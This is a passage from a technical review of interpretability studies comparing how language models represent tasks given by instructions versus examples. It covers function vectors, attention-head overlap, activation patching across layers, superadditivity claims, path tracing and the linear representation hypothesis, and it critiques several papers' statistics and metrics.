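| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 20% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 18% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-2-7B | 13% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 7% | 18% | 80% | 77% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17% | 17% | 73% | 82% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 15% | 16% | 77% | 84% |

No model scores above 20% with a query alone or with shuffled examples, so a vector has a lot of room to improve the score. Davidson and colleagues tested each kind of vector mainly in the setting closest to the one it came from. They added demonstration FVs to prompts with shuffled examples, and instruction FVs to the query alone. They added both kinds about a third of the way up the network, after layer 9 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter Llamas and layer 11 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

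In the best models, instruction FVs raised accuracy on the bare query from below 20% to above 50%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the representations to be too varied for a sum over a few heads to capture, since people can state a task in many ways. The vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models. The base Llama-3.1-8B gained little, partly because the researchers didn't add the vector at layer 15, the best layer for that model's instruction FVs. Choosing the best layer for each model raised accuracy but didn't change the overall pattern.

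Instruction FVs were less accurate than demonstration FVs were on shuffled examples, but the two tests aren't equally hard. Davidson and colleagues chose the example heads for improving accuracy on shuffled examples, then tested the demonstration FV on the same kind of prompt. They chose the instruction heads on prompts that open with irrelevant text, but tested the instruction FV on prompts with no opening text.

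When the researchers swapped the tests, both kinds of vector did worse, especially instruction FVs. These were particularly poor at restoring a task in a prompt full of shuffled examples. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that someone who monitors a model for a task by looking for its demonstration FV could miss the task when a user states it in words or hides it in an unusual prompt.

They also see the weaker results for instructions as evidence that learning from examples is more basic. The accuracies without any vector only partly support this. All four base Llamas do better with ten examples than with an instruction, but OLMo-2-7B, also a base model, gets 82% right with an instruction and 73% with examples.

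### A small overlap, but far more than chance

In both the base and the post-trained 3-billion-parameter Llama, 7 of the 20 example heads are also among the 20 instruction heads. In both 8-billion-parameter versions, 4 are. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt mostly engage different heads.

Whether 4 or 7 is a small number depends on what one would expect if the two sets had nothing to do with each other. The 3-billion-parameter Llama has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in all. If someone picked 20 of these at random, each would have a 20 in 672 chance of also being an example head. The expected overlap is

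$$\frac{20 \times 20}{672} \approx 0.6$$

heads. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with its 1,024 heads, it is 400/1,024, or about 0.4. The observed overlaps are roughly ten times as large. Random picks would produce 7 or more shared heads less than once in a million tries in the smaller model, and 4 or more about 4 times in 10,000 in the larger one. Davidson and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows directly from their counts.

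Uniformly random selection is a somewhat easy baseline to exceed, because heads that matter for tasks tend to cluster in certain layers. If both sets came only from the middle half of the network, the expected overlap would double to 1.2 and 0.8, still far below the observed overlap. The data therefore rule out two separate mechanisms as firmly as they rule out a single shared one, which should give an overlap close to 20, allowing for some noise in the rankings.

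The lists of heads could also differ partly because the spoiled prompts differ. A list of countries with the wrong capitals still indicates that there is a task and that the answers are cities, while random tokens in place of an instruction indicate neither. An attention head that mainly contributes the information that the answer is a city would therefore score low in the example condition, where the spoiled prompt already supplies that information, and high in the instruction condition. All three replacements gave similar results, which makes this less likely to explain most of the difference, because one of them, another task's instruction, still indicates that there is a task. But even that replacement gives no hint of what type of answer to produce.

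Instructions and examples can use the same head without sharing a representation, since a head can output different vectors in different prompts. Davidson and colleagues compared the average outputs of the shared heads using cosine similarity. The outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. The similarity between instructions and examples increased in later layers, where most of the shared heads are. The model may process the two kinds of prompt differently at first and more similarly as it gets closer to an answer. The similarity in later layers could also mean that the heads have begun to represent the answer or its type, which is the same in both cases. Averaging over many queries doesn't remove what all the answers have in common, such as being a city.

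*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* also compares instructions with examples, but puts more weight on what they have in common. It reports that a model uses some of the same mechanisms for both, even when its accuracy varies a great deal from prompt to prompt. This is compatible with an overlap of 4 or 7 heads out of 20, since a model can share some mechanisms between the two kinds of prompt while using mostly different heads, especially if the shared components have a large effect.

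### Instructions depend less on a few strong heads

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the example heads also have larger effects than the instruction heads. Patching in one of the 20 example heads raises the probability of the right answer by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 for one of the 20 instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues report the ratio of the example heads' effects to the instruction heads' effects for the top 10, 20 and 100 heads of each kind.

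| Model | Mean, top 10 | Mean, top 20 | Mean, top 100 | Median, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The advantage for examples comes mostly from a few very strong heads. It shrinks as the number of top heads counted goes from 10 to 100, and the medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values, are much closer to 1. In OLMo-2-7B, the typical head in the top 100 has twice as large an effect for instructions as for examples. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models represent tasks given by instructions more diffusely, with more heads each contributing a little.

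A high ratio alone would be poor evidence for this, because heads might have larger effects on shuffled examples than on spoiled instructions. But a difference in overall scale would affect the ratios for the top 10 and top 100 heads equally, so dividing one by the other cancels it. In all 12 models, the ten strongest heads account for a 1.6 to 2.2 times larger share of the top hundred's total effect when the task comes from examples than when it comes from instructions. This calculation is not in the paper, but it supports the paper's conclusion.

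The scores can't show whether instructions are diffuse for each task or only on average, because the researchers ranked heads by their average effect across all the tasks. Suppose one handful of heads carried the instruction to name a capital and a different handful carried the one to translate. Each head would have a large effect on a few tasks and almost none on the rest, so its average effect would be modest. Instructions would then look diffuse even though each one relied on only a few heads. Patching one head at a time also underestimates the effect of heads that only work together.

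### Adding both vectors at once

If the two vectors contain different information about a task, a model should do better with both than with either one. Davidson and colleagues added the demonstration FV and the instruction FV after the same layer, and accuracy was higher than with either vector alone in every main model except the base Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors didn't seem to interfere with each other, even though they were extracted separately. When the researchers tested different pairs of layers, adding both vectors at the same layer worked best in three of the four main models. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, adding the demonstration FV at layer 10 and the instruction FV at layer 8 worked best.

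Adding two vectors also changes the residual stream more than adding one. To test the effect of this larger change, the researchers added the same function vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding one vector of each kind, and occasionally better. At least part of the gain from combining the two kinds therefore comes from the larger change rather than the extra information.

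Doubling a single vector matched the combination less often when the researchers tested vectors in the setting opposite to the one they came from, and also when they used the best layer instead of a fixed one. This suggests that the two vectors complement each other to some extent, because a combined vector holds something suited to each kind of prompt, which a doubled one lacks. To measure how much, one would have to find the best length for each single vector before comparing it with the combination. Davidson and colleagues leave the size of the two effects to later work.

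The paper also presents the result as support for the common practice of giving a model both an instruction and examples. This support is modest, given the doubling control. Adding two vectors at one position also may not have the same effect as including both kinds of text in a prompt, where the model can use the instruction to interpret the examples.

### Do instruction heads serve examples better than the reverse?

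Davidson and colleagues argue that models follow instructions using heads that already play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions. This would fit the idea that learning from examples comes first and that instruction following partly builds on it.

One piece of evidence comes from mixed function vectors, which use heads chosen with one kind of prompt but average those heads' outputs over the other kind. The researchers built one mixed vector from the instruction heads' outputs on prompts with examples, and the opposite one from the example heads' outputs on prompts with instructions. They compare this to brain imaging, where scientists use one task to locate a region and then record its activity during another.

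Both mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones in every case. The vector that combined instruction heads with outputs from examples usually did better than the reverse combination, and the gap widened when the researchers used the best layer for each vector. The base models were an exception in the test with shuffled examples. As controls, the team built vectors from the heads with the least effect on either kind of prompt, which left accuracy at its starting level, and from the heads with the most negative effects, which often lowered it. The mixed vectors' effect therefore depended on which 20 heads were used.

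But the two mixed vectors differ both in their heads and in the kind of prompt the heads' outputs were recorded from. If outputs recorded from examples contain a clearer version of the task, whichever heads they come from, the vector with those outputs would do better even if neither set of heads were more useful to the other kind of prompt. The lopsided account predicts the result, but the difference in outputs could also explain it.

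The second piece of evidence is how much each set of heads affects the other kind of prompt. The table shows the average CIE per head, in percentage points. The percentage in brackets is that effect relative to the effect of the prompt's own set of heads. For example, in Llama-3.2-3B, instruction heads have 21% as much effect on example prompts as example heads do.

| Model | On examples: example heads | On examples: instruction heads | On instructions: instruction heads | On instructions: example heads |
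|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 (21%) | 0.36 | 0.18 (50%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 (16%) | 0.72 | 0.27 (37%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 (23%) | 0.28 | 0.10 (33%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 (25%) | 0.67 | 0.19 (28%) |

Davidson and colleagues compare the absolute scores. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, instruction heads raise the probability of the right answer by 0.41 points on examples, while example heads raise it by 0.27 points on instructions. The other three models show the same pattern, which the researchers take to mean that instruction heads help more with examples than example heads help with instructions.

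Example heads look more useful than instruction heads when their effects are measured as a share of the native heads' effect rather than in percentage points. These shares are not in the paper. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, instruction heads have only 16% of the native heads' effect on examples, while example heads have 37% of the native heads' effect on instructions. Example heads have the higher share in all four models, although the difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is only 28% to 25%.

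Davidson and colleagues anticipated the objection that effects might be larger on examples in general. They point out that the median effect over all the heads in a model is larger on instructions, in some models several times larger, so instruction heads would be even further ahead if measured against the median head. But the median head's effect is about a thousandth of a percentage point or less, which is a poor guide to how large an effect a strong head can have. The strongest heads have effects two to five times as large on examples as on instructions, and the visiting heads are among the stronger ones.

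The shared heads complicate both comparisons. In the 3-billion-parameter models, 7 of the 20 visiting heads also belong to the native set, and the averages combine them with the other 13. These seven could produce most of a visiting set's effect. Without separate scores for the heads that belong to only one set, the data don't establish that either kind of prompt makes more use of the other's heads.

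### What the comparison leaves open

The tasks in these experiments are simple and have short answers. Davidson and colleagues left out six datasets, including sentiment and news classification, because the instructions often didn't specify which labels the model should use, whereas examples show them. Excluding these datasets keeps the comparison fair, but it also removes a type of task where the two kinds of prompt give the model clearly different information. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each setting once, with a single prompt template.

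The researchers also say that their method didn't find a common representation, but that this doesn't prove there is none. One could exist at a token before the last one, in the output of the MLPs, or across too many heads to show up in a top-20 list. The study doesn't test task vectors, which would also include contributions from the MLPs and the remaining heads.

### Heads that read the question

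A different method of finding heads gives a clearer picture of what instruction heads might do. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer a question about a passage of text. Like an instruction, a question states in words what the model should do with the rest of the text, although the two aren't quite the same. They used post-trained models from three developers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

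The study used AttnLRP instead of patching heads one by one. AttnLRP starts with the score that the model gives its answer and works backwards, dividing the score layer by layer among the components that contributed to it, until it reaches the input. Each component's share is its relevance. One backward pass gives the relevance of every head.

The first step was to separate heads that use the prompt from heads that use knowledge stored in the model's weights. To do this, Kahardipraja and colleagues gave the models passages with false information. One says that the boxer Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter. If the model then answers "firefighter" to a question about Tyson's work, the answer must come from the passage. If it answers "boxer" without any passage, the answer must come from its weights. Each head's score is its average relevance in the first situation minus its average relevance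 in the second:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\left[R^h(y_{\text{false}})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\left[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\right]$$

They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest-scoring heads "parametric heads". In Llama, disabling 20 heads of the relevant kind reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and whether the model was given a passage. Disabling random heads made almost no difference.

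Disabling in-context heads also hurt performance when there was no passage at all. If these heads only looked up facts in a passage, they should have had nothing to do in that case. Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected that some of them read the question. To identify these, they calculated how much of a head's relevance came from its attention to the question:

$$\rho^h_{\text{task}} = \sum_{j \in J_{\text{task}}} \sum_i R^+\!\left(A^h_{i,j} \mid y\right)$$

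Here $A^h_{i,j}$ is the weight with which head $h$ at position $i$ attends to position $j$, $R^+$ counts only positive relevance for the answer $y$, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the set of positions the question occupies. A head scores high only if its attention to the question contributes to the answer. Attention alone would be a poor measure, because many heads attend heavily to the first token of any text.

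The heads with the highest scores are the task heads. Applying the same calculation to the answer's position in the passage identifies retrieval heads, which copy text. Relevance for the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance for the answer peaked later. This order makes sense if the model has to determine what information is needed before it can locate it in the passage.

Kahardipraja and colleagues tested whether task heads encode the question, using short biographies of real people that gave each person's date of birth, birthplace, education and occupation. They recorded the outputs of 40 task heads for a question about one of these attributes. They then gave the model another person's biography with no question after it, and inserted the recorded outputs at the last token and at each token the model generated. If the heads encode "where was this person born?", the model should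 give the new person's birthplace.

The models' answers contained the requested information 94.8% of the time in Llama, 88.5% in Mistral and 88.0% in Gemma, compared with 18.0%, 9.5% and 7.5% when the outputs came from 40 random heads. Because the biography had changed, the heads can't have been supplying a stored answer. By contrast, in a comparable test, inserting the outputs of parametric heads into a question about an unrelated person made the model give facts about the original person in 35% to 44% of cases.

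Kahardipraja and colleagues call the inserted outputs function vectors, but they scaled each head's output and inserted it separately, whereas Davidson and colleagues added up 20 outputs and inserted the sum once, at a single layer. The intervention on task heads is thus much more extensive, so its higher success rate doesn't show that relevance is a better way to pick heads. The experiment also used only four questions, all about attributes that the text stated outright. It does add evidence about where the heads get their information, because Kahardipraja and colleagues chose these heads for attending to the words that state the task, while CIE measures only a head's effect on the answer.

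The study used no prompts made of examples, so it can't show whether task heads also help a model learn from examples. It does show that the heads depend on the kind of task. Kahardipraja and colleagues couldn't make a model translate by using the task heads for question answering. When they applied the same procedure to translation prompts, they found 15 heads that worked. Patching these in made the model translate between several pairs of languages without an instruction, about as well as it did with one.

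This result makes the diffuse pattern in Davidson and colleagues' scores harder to interpret. Fifteen heads are enough to carry an instruction to translate, and they work across different source and target languages, so a written instruction can have a compact representation. If other families of tasks have their own sets of heads, a ranking that averages over 50 tasks would favour heads that help a little with every task and could miss heads that matter a great deal for one family. Some of the missed heads might also be active when the task comes from examples.

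## Patching and path tracing at the end of an instruction

Davidson and colleagues took their instruction FVs from the last colon of the prompt, where the model has already read the query. By then it may have processed the instruction in either of two ways, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call eager and just-in-time. In eager processing the model condenses the instruction as soon as it ends, while in just-in-time processing it works out the task only after reading the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for eager processing in the instruction vector (IV), which in the Egypt prompt comes from the colon after "city".

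The model computes some state at that colon regardless of what it does later. The experiment tests whether this state contains enough information about the task to help with a query after the instruction's text is removed.

### The tasks and the patch

The models are OLMo-2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base, an SFT and a DPO version. The 1-billion-parameter models have 16 layers and the 7-billion-parameter models have 32. Layers are numbered from 0.

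Four of the eight tasks form two pairs. Within a pair the queries are identical and only the instruction differs. One pair asks for an adjective's comparative form or its antonym, so "hot" should lead to "hotter" or to "cold". The other asks for an animal's typical colour, or whether it can fly. ChatGPT-5-nano wrote about 200 samples for each of these tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand. The other four tasks come from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models:

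- decide whether a sentence correctly interprets a metaphor (metaphors)
- decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no (implicatures)
- count the objects in a sentence (counting)
- pick the sarcastic one of two statements (sarcasm)

A model that can't follow an instruction may have no useful representation of it, so the researchers first checked whether the models' answers were at least of the right type, such as a colour for the colour task. For most models and tasks, more than half of the answers were of the right type.

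The patch takes three runs. In the first, the model reads the instruction and the query, and the researchers save the residual stream at the last instruction token after a given layer. In the second, the model reads a meaningless filler token followed by the same query. In the third, it reads the filler and the query again, but the researchers replace the filler's state at that layer with the saved state. The third prompt contains no words from the instruction, and the saved state can't contain the answer to the query because the model computed that state before reading the query.

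To measure the effect, Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly used the reciprocal rank of the correct answer. If the answer is the model's top choice, its reciprocal rank is 1. If it is in second place, the value is 1/2, and in tenth place 1/10. The gain is the value with the patch minus the value with the filler, averaged over the prompts. The best gains from patching one or two layers of the DPO models were:

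| Task | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Comparative | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Animal colour | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Can it fly? | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Metaphors | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Implicatures | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Counting | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sarcasm | 0.01 | 0.07 |

These gains are small. If the answers started far down the list, moving the answer to first place on 13 of 100 prompts, or to eighth place on all of them, would give a gain of about 0.13. On most of the BIG-bench tasks, the patch did almost nothing. The state at the end of an instruction contains something useful for some tasks, which supports eager processing on those tasks. But the gains don't show how much of the instruction's effect the state carries, because the comparison is with a filler and not with the full instruction. A model could also condense the instruction early and still reread it after the query.

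The task itself may not always be the useful part of the patched state. For the comparative task, the best result in the 1B DPO model came from layer 0 alone. After a single layer, the state can hold little more than a mixture of the instruction's words. That mixture might be enough, since "comparative" is a strong hint, but replacing a meaningless token with a full stop might also help a little by itself. A patch from an unrelated instruction would separate these explanations. Similarly, the flying task's instruction ends with a request to print "yes" or "no", and a state that carried only this request would rank the right answer first or second.

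### Two layers are sometimes worth more than their sum

The most striking claim in the study concerns patches at two layers in the same run. Write $f(i)$ for the gain from patching layer $i$ alone and $f(i,j)$ for the gain from patching both. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that

$$f(i,j) \geq f(i) + f(j)$$

and call this property superadditivity. The following example uses invented ranks for "Cairo", after a patch from the instruction to name a capital:

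| Patched layers | Invented rank of "Cairo" | Reciprocal rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.05 | – |
| Layer 4 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layer 8 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Layers 4 and 8 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The separate gains add up to 0.10, but the double patch yields 0.15, so the effect is superadditive.

In the real data, only some pairs of layers behave like this. The paper lists just the ten best combinations for each model and task, so for some single layers we can give only an upper limit.

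| Model and task | Layers | Gain from the lower layer | Gain from the higher layer | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base, can it fly? | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 7B SFT, can it fly? | 0 and 13 | 0.02 | at most 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1B base, animal colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1B DPO, antonym | 0 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Layers 4 and 8 of the 1B base model give the clearest evidence that IVs can be superadditive. Adding a third layer can help further, and layers 5, 8 and 10 together reach 0.22 on the same task. On the colour task, however, the effects of two good layers overlap, so patching both works better than patching either one but falls well short of the sum. On the antonym task, patching both layers is worse than patching either one. Only certain combinations are therefore superadditive, and the general claim that IVs are superadditive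 is too strong.

In a double patch, the patch at layer 8 overwrites the entire state at the filler's position, including any effects the patch at layer 4 had there. The layer 4 patch can then affect the answer only through the query's tokens, which could attend to the filler's position in the layers between the two patches.

Patching only layer 4 lets the query's tokens attend to the instruction early on, but the state at the filler's position then develops without the rest of the instruction to attend to, and diverges from what it would have been in the original prompt. Patching only layer 8 makes the later state correct, but by then the query's tokens have gone through the first half of the network without any instruction. If they need the instruction at both stages, neither patch will do much alone, but both together may have a large effect. This explanation requires only that the model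 use the instruction more than once, not that the two vectors interact in a special way.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which studied factual recall rather than instructions, also found that patching several neighbouring MLP layers at once typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than adding up their separate effects. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studied models that read bar charts, interprets a larger effect from several layers as accumulated recovery, not as a sign that each layer performs the same operation. This cautious interpretation also suits the IV results.

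Patching more layers doesn't always help. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) studied prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as an engineer who reviews a design. Xu tried to replace the persona's description with activations at the last token of the prompt, and measured how far the model's predictions were from those with the description in place, where 0 means no difference. The median distance was 3.05 without a patch, 2.84 with one layer patched, 2.81 with three and 3.04 with seven. Xu's explanation is that the model keeps attending to the persona's words while it writes, and the activations at one token can't replace them.

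### Could the metric produce the effect?

In the invented example, each patch halves the rank of "Cairo" whether or not the other is applied, so one patch lowers it from 20 to 10 and both lower it to 5. Described this way, the two layers don't interact. Their combined effect looks superadditive only because reciprocal rank doubles each time the rank halves. One patch therefore adds 0.05 to the reciprocal rank, while both together add 0.15.

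*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. One such measure is the answer's logit minus a competing answer's logit. It gives this advice because most patching effects add up in logits, while probabilities grow exponentially with the logits and exaggerate changes near a threshold.

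Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the answer's own logit, not its lead over a rival. They acknowledge a weakness in this measure, which is that a patched state with large values may raise the logits of all tokens together. In one extreme case, patching a pair of layers in the 1B base model raised the logit of the correct count by 8.72, but the answer's reciprocal rank didn't change to two decimal places. For the flying task in the same model, patching layers 4 and 8 gave the clearest superadditive gain in rank, but every patch of one or two layers lowered the answer's logit, so its rivals' logits must have fallen further.

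With that reservation, these are some of the logit changes:

| Model and task | Layers | Lower layer | Higher layer | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B SFT, implicatures | 13 and 14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 1B SFT, sarcasm | 13 and 14 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1B base, metaphors | 0 and 1 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 10.45 | at most 4.86 |
| 1B base, antonym | 3 and 5 | −5.42 | −6.17 | −11.59 | −6.29 |

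Only the sarcasm case looks like cooperation, and the effect is small. The antonym case satisfies the inequality, since −6.29 is greater than −11.59, but it isn't cooperation. Each patch alone does about as much damage as both together, presumably because either one already does nearly all the damage possible. The patched position is also the first in the prompt, which many heads attend to heavily, so replacing its state could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to instructions.

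Replacing the last layer's output at an earlier position should have no effect, because nothing in the network uses that output. It has no effect on reciprocal rank or the BIG-bench logits, but it changes the logits for the adjective and animal tasks. For animal colours in the 1B base model, patching layer 15 as well as layer 6 raises the logit gain from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjective and animal logits apparently come from a somewhat different intervention, which makes them a poor check on the ranks.

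The statistical tests don't settle the matter either. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks, with t values from about −985 to −4,999 and p-values around $10^{-200}$. A t value is the distance between an observed average and a reference value, divided by the standard error of the average. The reported values are exactly those that result from scoring each of 100 prompts as 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it didn't, then comparing the average score with 50 instead of 0.5. If it held on one prompt in 100, for instance, the average and its standard error would both be 0.01, and

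$$t = \frac{0.01 - 50}{0.01} = -4999$$

With 99 prompts in 100, the result would be −4,901, which also appears several times. This looks like a fraction mistaken for a percentage. An average between 0 and 1 is always far from 50, so the test would be significant for any data.

One can calculate from the t and p-values how many prompts satisfied the inequality. For the 1B base model and the flying task, it held on 57 of 100 prompts with layers 4 and 8, on 72 with layers 3 and 8, and on 88 with layers 5 and 8. For the SFT model's best pair on this task, it held on only 39. For layers 0 and 3 on antonyms in the DPO model, it held on 67, even though patching both layers did worse on average than patching either one alone. This can happen because the inequality also holds when its two sides are equal, so a prompt on which no patch has any effect counts as a success.

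A few large differences in average reciprocal rank remain, mostly on the flying task. They may well be real, and the need to read the instruction at several depths would explain them. It is unclear whether they would also appear on a measure such as how far the answer's score exceeds those of the alternatives.

### Separable tasks and the linear representation hypothesis

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also compared the positions of different tasks' IVs. For each paired task, ChatGPT-5-nano wrote 200 rephrasings of the instruction, which the researchers checked by hand. A linear probe, which separates classes with flat boundaries, distinguished the tasks with more than 98% accuracy in both base and tuned models. A two-dimensional projection also showed a cluster for each task, though the clusters for comparatives and antonyms overlapped. Some of the separation between tasks may be due to vocabulary,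 since it is hard to ask for an antonym in 200 ways without often using "antonym" or "opposite".

The researchers see a tension between these neat clusters and the superadditive effects, and argue that it raises doubts about how broadly the linear representation hypothesis applies. A lot of research on the internals of neural networks relies on this hypothesis, including much of the work with probes and with vectors added to activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, which says that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In the classic example, from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if the space had a direction for gender.

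The strong form of the hypothesis covers all the features that a network uses. It has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form covers only some features, which makes it hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation can be tested only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, whether the same activations look linear depends on how the feature is defined. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at reading whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when asked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

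Even for one feature, "linear" can mean several things. In Park and colleagues' version, as Lee and colleagues describe it, pairs of inputs that differ only in one concept lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats linear decodability as one formulation among several. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates how a network writes a feature into its activations from how easily a linear readout can recover it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes a feature that only lies along one direction from one that is linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that two features together produce the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature produces a longer vector.

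The probe on IVs supports the version about measurement but doesn't test the others. Superadditivity doesn't directly contradict any of these versions, because they all describe how a feature appears in one activation space, while a double patch changes two layers and measures the effect on the network's output. Attention, MLPs and normalization are all nonlinear. For example, if a later MLP responds only when it receives a clear signal from both layers 4 and 8, the combined effect of the two patches would exceed the sum of their separate effects, even if each signal were represented linearly in its own layer.

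A more direct test of addition would combine two features at the same layer. Xu did something like this with personas and tasks, measuring how the state at the last prompt token changes when one adds a persona, a task, or both. In layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a tuned model with 26 layers, the joint change and the sum of the separate changes had a median cosine similarity of 0.87. Replacing the true state with one built from the sum had almost no effect on the next ten tokens at layer 6, and a moderate effect at layer 14. But the persona's description was still in the prompt, where later layers could use it. When Xu removed the persona's share from the state at layer 14, words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 answers, compared with 16 when Xu left the state alone. So the changes roughly add up, but the model may not depend much on this particular state.

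Superadditivity is a problem for the common assumption that one can test components one at a time and rank them by their scores. If a component works only in combination with another, patching it alone will underestimate its importance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that such cases also invalidate the graphs researchers use to describe circuits, since an edge in a graph links only two components. That seems too strong. A node in a causal graph can depend on several others through any function, including one that needs all of them at once, so the problem is scoring the edges separately, not using a graph.

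The same practice could have made instructions look more diffuse than they are in Davidson and colleagues' ranking of heads, if the heads for instructions work together more than those for examples. The IV experiments make this possibility worth testing but don't establish it, because they patched whole residual-stream states and included no examples.

### Tracing paths without patching

Patching components one by one is a poor way to find out how a model uses an instruction if the components' effects aren't additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore developed a method that doesn't intervene on the model. It splits the computation for a single prompt into a very large number of paths from input tokens to the answer. These paths' contributions are additive.

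To do that, they replace each nonlinear step with a linear stand-in that gives the same result for this prompt. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix $W_2$. With the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, the numbers 3 and −2 become 3 and 0. Multiplying the first by 1 and the second by 0 would have the same effect. Once the input is known, a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros can therefore take the place of the function:

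$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2 D W_1 x = V x$$

The matrix $V$ is valid for this input and others very close to it. Another input may switch off different numbers and so require a different $D$. The method also computes the normalization mean and standard deviation for the current input, then holds them fixed, along with the attention weights the model used on this prompt.

With these stand-ins, a whole layer becomes a sum of linear steps:

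$$x_i^{\text{next}} = U'(I + V)\,U\left(x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, W^h x_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the state at position $i$, $a^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $W^h$ is the matrix the head applies to what it reads, and $U$ and $U'$ are the two normalizations. Information can stay at its position or travel through one of the heads, and it can then pass through the MLP or go around it. A layer with $H$ heads therefore has $2(H+1)$ types of step. With 16 heads per layer, there would be 34 types, and 16 layers would give more than $10^{24}$ combinations.

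That is far too many to examine, so the researchers follow each head only to the position it attends to most. A path is then a chain of matrices $P$ that leads from a token's initial vector $e$ to the vocabulary scores $W_U P e$. They keep a path if these scores put the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. This leaves at most on the order of a thousand paths per token.

The number of good paths starting at each token usually peaked at the last token of the instruction, which is consistent with the idea that the model has condensed the instruction there. If good paths were spread at random, their number should fall steadily from the first token of the prompt to the last, because paths that start near the end have fewer later positions to branch through.

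The flying task was an exception. Its instruction is a complete request followed by a second sentence about the format of the answer, and the peak came at the full stop after the first sentence. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as further evidence for eager processing, meaning that the model condenses the request as soon as it is complete. The patching experiments always used the last token of the instruction, so for this task they took the state from a less important position, yet the task still produced the best case of superadditivity.

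Punctuation is a possible alternative explanation. Every instruction in the study ends in a full stop or a colon, and the exceptional peak was also at a full stop. By the formula above, a path that begins at a full stop starts with that token's initial vector, which is the same in every prompt and contains no information about antonyms or animals. The words of the instruction can affect such a path only indirectly, by changing where the heads attend and which parts of the MLPs are active. A high count might therefore reflect something about full stops themselves. Testing instructions without final punctuation, or with a full stop in an irrelevant place, would help distinguish these explanations.

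### Do instruction vectors select circuits?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then asked which heads the paths from the end of the instruction go through. For each task, they counted how often each head took part in a path that passed the filter, over 100 prompts. The pattern of counts for comparatives, antonyms and animal colours was almost the same in layers 0 to 3 but differed from task to task in later layers. For the flying task, the pattern at the first full stop resembled the one for colours, but the pattern at the final full stop was quite different.

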